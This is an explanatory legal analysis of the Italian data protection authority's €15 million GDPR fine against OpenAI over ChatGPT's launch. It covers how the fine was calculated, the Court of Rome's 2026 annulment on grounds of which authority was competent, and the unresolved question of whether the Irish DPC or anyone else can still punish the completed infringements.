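### The questions sent to Ireland

The Garante sent two important questions to the Irish DPC because it believed they concerned continuing infringements and that it had kept competence only over completed ones. One was whether legitimate interest was a valid basis for training on the data of users and non-users, and the other was about accuracy. OpenAI had told the Garante that it corrected false statements about people through further training where possible, and otherwise blocked the person's information from ChatGPT's answers. The Garante considered the problem of inaccuracy far from solved, but made no finding on it.

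The fine punished OpenAI for launching ChatGPT without the necessary preparation. It settled little about whether anyone can lawfully build such a model from public web pages, which was one of the hardest questions raised by the March 2023 order.

### The calculation

The GDPR caps fines for less serious types of infringement, such as failing to report a leak, at €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For more serious types, the cap is €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher. OpenAI's turnover in 2023 was about $1.03 billion, which the Garante converted to €948 million. The percentages gave the higher amounts, so the caps were about €19 million and €38 million.

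The Garante treated the infringements on legal basis, transparency and age verification as a single course of conduct. Under Article 83(3) GDPR, the total fine for linked infringements cannot exceed the maximum for the most serious one, which here was transparency. The unreported leak and the disobeyed order were separate infringements, each with its own maximum.

The Garante said it followed EDPB guidelines, under which an authority first rates how serious an infringement is and then picks a starting amount: up to 10% of the ceiling for low seriousness, 10–20% for medium and 20–100% for high. The authority can then raise or lower that amount. The table applies those percentages to OpenAI's turnover.

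| Infringement | Seriousness | Ceiling | Range for the starting amount | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis, transparency and age verification | High | €37.9 million | €7.6–37.9 million | €9,000,000 |
| Unreported incident | Low | €19.0 million | €0–1.9 million | €320,000 |
| Information campaign | High | €37.9 million | €7.6–37.9 million | €5,680,000 |
| **Total** | | | | **€15,000,000** |

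The total came to 1.58% of turnover. The Garante gave three kinds of reason for the amount.

EU case law requires an authority to show fault before it can impose a fine, and OpenAI argued that the Garante had not done so. The Garante replied that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it knew that it was breaking the GDPR. It considered OpenAI grossly negligent because it had launched a worldwide service without minimum safeguards and turned to compliance only after the service succeeded.

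The Garante treated two findings as aggravating factors. OpenAI bore a high degree of responsibility because it had no suitable protections in place at launch, and the infringements had given it a competitive advantage and so a financial benefit. OpenAI denied any such gain, and the Garante did not put a figure on it.

The Garante treated several steps OpenAI had taken as mitigating factors. The company had improved its privacy policy and made it easier to find, introduced age gates and limited the personal data used in training. In its press release, the Garante said it had also considered the company's cooperative attitude.

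The Garante did not disclose its starting amounts or how much each factor changed them. The €5.68 million for the campaign is below the bottom of the starting range for a highly serious infringement, yet none of the listed improvements concerned the campaign. The two amounts that are not round numbers add up to exactly €6 million, so the Garante may have settled on a round total and then divided it. The final order also mistakenly cites Article 32, on security, instead of Article 33, and its list of infringements omits the disobeyed order.

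OpenAI could have ended the dispute by paying half the fine, €7.5 million, within 60 days. It chose to appeal.

### The new campaign

The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, using Article 166(7) of Italy's Privacy Code for the first time. OpenAI had 60 days to submit a plan and, once the Garante approved it, 45 days to start. The campaign had to explain how ChatGPT works, how OpenAI collects data from users and non-users for training, and how people can object or have their data erased. OpenAI had to report to the Garante within 60 days of the campaign ending.

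Chiara thinks such a campaign could be an effective and proportionate way to inform people who don't use the service. It suited the problem better than a fine, which doesn't inform non-users of their rights. But OpenAI never had to run it, because its appeal automatically suspended this part of the decision.

### Was the fine disproportionate?

OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period, which implies revenue of a little over €750,000. The GDPR's ceilings on fines depend on worldwide turnover rather than national revenue, partly so that a fine still matters to a large company. Italian revenue is also a poor guide to the effect on people, since most users and all non-users paid nothing.

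The Garante pointed instead to the number of people involved. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, so the €9 million for the main infringements works out at €5 per user. The Garante added that training had potentially affected everyone in Italy whose information was on the public web. It did not establish how many people's data OpenAI had used, but the EDPB's guidelines allow authorities to count those potentially affected. The infringements lasted only four months, but the Garante gave OpenAI little credit for this because they ended only when it intervened.

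A better objection is that the Garante had authority only in Italy, yet it treated the global reach of the processing as a reason to be more severe. Before OpenAI had a lead authority, every other EU country could also have fined it. If all 27 had fined it 1.58% of its worldwide turnover, the total would have been about 43% of a year's turnover. None of the others imposed a fine for the launch period.

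The law professor Theodore Christakis questioned the fine when the Garante announced it because it was almost as large as the €20 million imposed on Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, in 2022, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Clearview had collected over 10 billion facial images from the internet and converted them into biometric data so its customers could identify people. In that case the Garante did examine legitimate interest and rejected it. It also ordered Clearview to erase the data of people in Italy, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition*.

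Clearview's conduct was clearly worse, but the Garante also punished it more heavily than it appears from the two totals. EDRi's *Italian DPA fines Clearview AI for illegally monitoring and processing biometric data* describes the €20 million as the highest fine available under the GDPR. The Garante fined OpenAI €9 million for comparable infringements, less than half that sum and about 24% of the maximum OpenAI faced. Christakis himself thought the findings against OpenAI were "difficult to contest on the merits".

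The €9 million for the three main infringements therefore seems defensible. The €5.68 million for the campaign is harder to justify. The Garante had let ChatGPT return because of OpenAI's commitments and had reason to enforce them, but this amount is nearly two-thirds of the €9 million, and the Garante also ordered a much longer campaign. OpenAI challenged both the amount of the fine and the new campaign in its appeal, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision without examining either.

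## Why did the Court of Rome annul the fine, and was it right?

The Court of Rome annulled the fine because OpenAI had acquired an establishment in the EU before the Garante decided the case. OpenAI founded a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, on 24 March 2023, six days before the Garante's emergency order. The Garante opened proceedings for a fine on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, the Irish DPC formally recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's EU establishment and so became OpenAI's lead authority. The Garante adopted its decision on 2 November 2024.

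Founding the subsidiary had not by itself created an establishment. OpenAI told the Garante that OpenAI Ireland had served users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland since 15 February 2024, according to Garante privacy. The move was meant to have the Irish DPC oversee OpenAI's compliance, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*. The Garante accepted that the Irish DPC was the lead authority from that date, but argued that it could still punish infringements that were already over.

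### The appeal

OpenAI asked the court to annul the fine and the new information campaign, or at least to reduce the fine. The judgment lists OpenAI's ten grounds (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The first two concerned the Garante's competence, and the third disputed that the GDPR had applied to OpenAI since ChatGPT's launch. The next five contested the individual infringements, and the last two challenged the fine and the campaign.

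On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million, payable on first demand, from a major bank or insurer. OpenAI did so in May. The court had planned to decide the case on 17 December 2025 but postponed it to 18 March 2026 to hear oral argument. That day Judge Damiana Colla, sitting alone, upheld the first of OpenAI's ten grounds without examining the others, annulled the whole decision and released the guarantee. Each side had to bear its own costs, partly because the legal questions were new.

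OpenAI's American lawyers, WSGR, announced that the company had won a "landmark" case. The court's reasons became public only on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

### Two readings of one opinion

The GDPR has no specific rule for a company that acquires an EU establishment while a national authority is investigating it. Both sides therefore relied on the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority*. The French and Swedish authorities had asked the EDPB at what point a change of establishment no longer affects which authority is competent.

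The EDPB chose the final decision as the cut-off. A company that creates its first establishment in Europe before then benefits from the one-stop-shop, and "every pending proceeding" passes to the authority of the country where it has settled. The first authority's earlier actions remain valid, and the new authority can use the evidence already gathered.

The Garante relied on a qualification in paragraph 16, where the EDPB wrote that the questions "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". A continuing infringement is a single act or omission that lasts for some time, and a continuous one is a series of similar offences. The Garante concluded that a case passes to the new lead authority only if the infringement is still going on when the establishment appears. For completed infringements, it applied the general rule in Article 55 GDPR, under which each authority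 is competent on its own territory. It accepted that two authorities might then have to divide a case.

The court held that every case without a final decision passes to the new lead authority, even if the infringement ended long before. On this reading, the Garante opened its proceedings lawfully in January 2024 but should have sent the whole file to Ireland in February.

### The court's reasons

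The court first reasoned that the EDPB would not have used the word "mainly" if it had wanted to limit its opinion to continuing infringements. It took paragraph 16 as a remark about frequency, meaning that the longer an infringement lasts, the more likely the company's establishment is to change before the case ends.

This is a better reading of "mainly" than the Garante's, which treated it as "only". But the EDPB's reason for the remark supports the Garante. The EDPB wrote that an infringement must have lasted for a certain period for a change of establishment to intervene. That makes sense if the change has to happen during the infringement. If it only has to happen during the proceedings, the length of the infringement wouldn't matter.

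The rest of the opinion supports the court. The French and Swedish authorities had suggested several moments at which competence might become fixed, from the arrival of a complaint to the final decision. These were all stages in an authority's handling of a case, and none was the end of the infringement. The EDPB also made no exception for completed infringements in its conclusion.

The court's second reason was legal certainty. It is clear whether an authority has adopted a final decision, but lawyers can disagree about whether an infringement is over. The Garante's own decision shows the difficulty. It classified the failures on transparency and age checks as completed on 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT launched, but when it set the fine it described them as lasting until 30 March 2023. In its argument on competence, it equated infringements linked under Article 83(3) GDPR with "continued"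 ones, yet it applied that article to the three main infringements to reach its €9 million after classifying all three as not continued. OpenAI's second ground of appeal was that the decision itself treated the infringements as continuing, so the Garante might have lost even under its own test.

However, it is certain only in hindsight how the court's rule applies. An authority that opens a case against a foreign company can't know whether the company will establish itself in another EU country before the case ends, and the company largely controls the timing.

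The court also objected that the Garante's test put the questions in the wrong order. A judge must decide whether an authority was competent before considering the merits, but whether an infringement is continuing is itself a question about the merits. This objection is less persuasive, because the dates alone sometimes show whether an infringement is continuing. The deadline for reporting the March 2023 leak, for example, expired that same month, whether or not OpenAI had met it. The court was more persuasive when it warned that the test would split cases with several charges between authorities, as had happened here.

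Both sides invoked the principle that an act is subject to the law in force at the time. The Garante argued that the relevant time was when the infringement occurred, when no lead authority existed, while OpenAI argued that it was when the decision was made. The court answered that the rule against retroactive law was irrelevant because the GDPR had applied throughout and only a fact had changed, OpenAI's establishment in the EU. This is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the facts that count are those at the time of the infringement or the decision.

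The court saw its view confirmed by other national authorities, which had opened proceedings on the same infringements and then sent their files to Ireland. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls this point "worth more than a thousand arguments". The point is weaker than that, because the court did not say whether those authorities regarded the infringements as completed. If they regarded them as continuing, they would have had to send the files to Ireland under the Garante's reading too. Cross-Border Data Forum reported that the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce had noted in 2024 that pending cases should move to the lead authority where infringements were "continuing or continuous". This time the quoted words did not include "mainly".

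Finally, the court considered whether any exception could have given the Garante competence. Under Article 56(2) GDPR, an authority may handle a case that concerns only an establishment in its country or substantially affects people only there. It may also take urgent provisional measures under Article 66, or act if the lead authority declines the case. The court found that none of these exceptions applied, but did not explain why for each infringement.

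The court was clearly right about most of the charges, since ChatGPT affected people across Europe and a fine is not a provisional measure. This is less clear for the €5.68 million OpenAI was fined for disobeying an order to inform the Italian public through Italian media, because that charge arguably concerned only people in Italy. Even so, Article 56(3) would have required the Garante to notify the Irish DPC first and let it choose whether to take the case.

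The court also cited two judgments of Italy's supreme court, the Court of Cassation, in which the Garante's power to punish depended on there being a company or a stable organisation in Italy. These judgments do little to support its decision, because the court accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened proceedings against OpenAI in 2023, which it could not have done if it needed such a presence.

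### Where the readings lead to different results

The disagreement is clearest over the incident report. The Garante dated this infringement to 23 March 2023, when the 72 hours for reporting the leak ran out. OpenAI Ireland did not exist until the next day, so the Garante argued that nothing that happened later in Ireland could affect its competence. The court considered the date irrelevant because the Garante had still not made a final decision when OpenAI became established in Ireland.

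The missing legal basis is harder to classify. The Garante treated OpenAI's failure to prove its choice of legal basis as a violation completed on 30 November 2022, but left the Irish DPC to decide whether legitimate interest was valid. This distinction is defensible because the first question concerns a missing assessment and the second concerns the processing itself. But two authorities would have judged the same training and might have reached conflicting conclusions. On the court's reading, the DPC should have received both questions together.

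The two readings lead to the same result for inaccurate output, which the Garante itself had referred to the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) as a continuing infringement. OpenAI had already told the Garante that it would discuss any accuracy problems with the DPC.

The Garante considered OpenAI's breach of its order completed on 15 May 2023, the deadline for the first information campaign. If the whole case belongs in Ireland, as the court's reading implies, the Irish DPC would oddly have to judge whether OpenAI had properly agreed newspaper notices and broadcasts with the Garante.

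### Could anyone still punish OpenAI?

The main critique of the judgment is *Establish, Then Escape?*, published in June 2026 by Theodore Christakis, the law professor who had questioned the size of the fine, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer. They argue that the court explained why the Garante lost its competence, but also needed to explain how the Irish DPC could have gained competence over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. A lead authority's power comes from the establishment, and in their view it does not cover conduct from before the establishment existed. If so, no authority in the EU can now punish OpenAI for how it launched ChatGPT.

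Christakis and Monga illustrate the danger with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that has no establishment in the EU. About a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel. If DeepSeek set up a subsidiary in one EU country and obtained recognition a month before one of those authorities issued a fine, the fine would be invalid under the court's rule, and the other authorities could no longer pursue their cases. If Christakis and Monga are right about the limits of a lead authority's power, that country's authority could not punish the completed infringements either.

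The first half of this example follows directly from the judgment. But an empty office would not be enough. To stop companies from choosing a convenient authority, the EDPB requires them to prove that their establishment is real. Only past conduct could escape punishment, because the new lead authority would clearly be competent over any infringement that DeepSeek was still committing.

OpenAI founded its Irish subsidiary before the Garante had issued any order, so it is a poor example of a company fleeing a fine. But under the judgment, companies can benefit from good timing. ADVANT Nctm, which supports the court's reasoning, advises AI companies that the choice of country and the speed of recognition are "a strategic lever for risk management".

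The firm argues that the charges remain intact and that the file "merely changes hands", with the Irish DPC presumably taking it up. The EDPB's opinion supports this view, because it says that the new lead authority takes over the pending case and continues it, even if the company previously had no European establishment. The court relied on that same passage to remove the Garante's competence, so it would be inconsistent to deny that the case continues under the new authority. It would also be awkward for OpenAI to challenge an Irish fine by arguing that the case had ended, since it told the Court of Rome that only the Irish DPC could establish and punish the infringements.

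The EDPB's opinion is not law, however. The court acknowledged this and treated the opinion as an authoritative guide, but an opinion cannot give the Irish DPC a power that the GDPR does not. Article 56 makes the lead authority competent for "cross-border processing", which Article 4(23) defines as processing in the context of the activities of one or more establishments in the EU. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. On a literal reading of that definition, its processing at that time was not cross-border, so Article 56 did not apply and the Garante was competent under the general rule in Article 55.

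The court quoted the definition but did not apply it to the launch period. The Garante had weakened its position by describing OpenAI's processing as cross-border in its decision. One argument against the literal reading is that OpenAI went on running ChatGPT after February 2024, so the same processing may have become cross-border once the Irish establishment took part in it. This argument holds for ongoing training and inaccurate answers, but it is weak for a report that OpenAI should have sent to Rome in March 2023.

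The court therefore read the EDPB's opinion better than the Garante did. But its conclusion is doubtful for infringements that had clearly ended, because the opinion is not binding and the GDPR's own definition supports the opposite result. The argument that nobody can punish those infringements is plausible, but it remains unproven until the Irish DPC acts or declines to act.

The Garante could have avoided much of the problem. It had OpenAI's account of the leak by May 2023, and the privacy policy it criticised was the one in force on 30 March 2023. If it had adopted a final decision on these points before 15 February 2024, its competence would have been secure under either reading. It could also have sent everything to Ireland and still influenced the result, because the Irish DPC would have had to show its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, including the Garante, which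 could have objected. In a case about WhatsApp's transparency, such objections led the EDPB to require a substantially higher fine than the Irish DPC had proposed, according to PPC Land.

### After the judgment

The Garante can appeal the judgment to the Court of Cassation. When it received the ruling on 19 March 2026, it did not yet have the court's reasons and could not say whether it would appeal. After the reasons became public, PPC Land still described an appeal as possible. There is no known report that the Garante has since filed one, but the latest accounts of the case date from June, so its position in December 2026 is uncertain.

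Christakis and Monga want the EU Court of Justice to decide whether Article 56 covers conduct from before a company had an establishment. Any national court may refer such a question, and a court of last instance such as the Court of Cassation normally must, unless the answer is obvious or the EU court has already given it. Christakis and Monga argue that the answer here is not obvious, and they are right, given the tension between the EDPB's opinion and the GDPR's definition. Judge Colla decided the case without referring the question, and no later reference is known.

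The Irish DPC isn't known to have issued a decision on the launch of ChatGPT either. It should have the material on legitimate interest and accuracy that the Garante ordered sent to it in November 2024, as well as the files from other authorities. It isn't publicly known whether the DPC has opened a formal inquiry based on those materials or received the rest of the Italian case since the judgment. In June, ADVANT Nctm only presumed that the DPC would deal with the charges.

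The Irish DPC has intervened against other AI developers. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and the pause lasted almost a year. In August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. The Cross-Border Data Forum cites both cases as evidence that regulators can change companies' behaviour without fining them. But both cases concerned current or planned training, whereas a case against OpenAI would punish it for what it failed to do before launching ChatGPT. OpenAI has since changed most of the practices that the Garante criticised.
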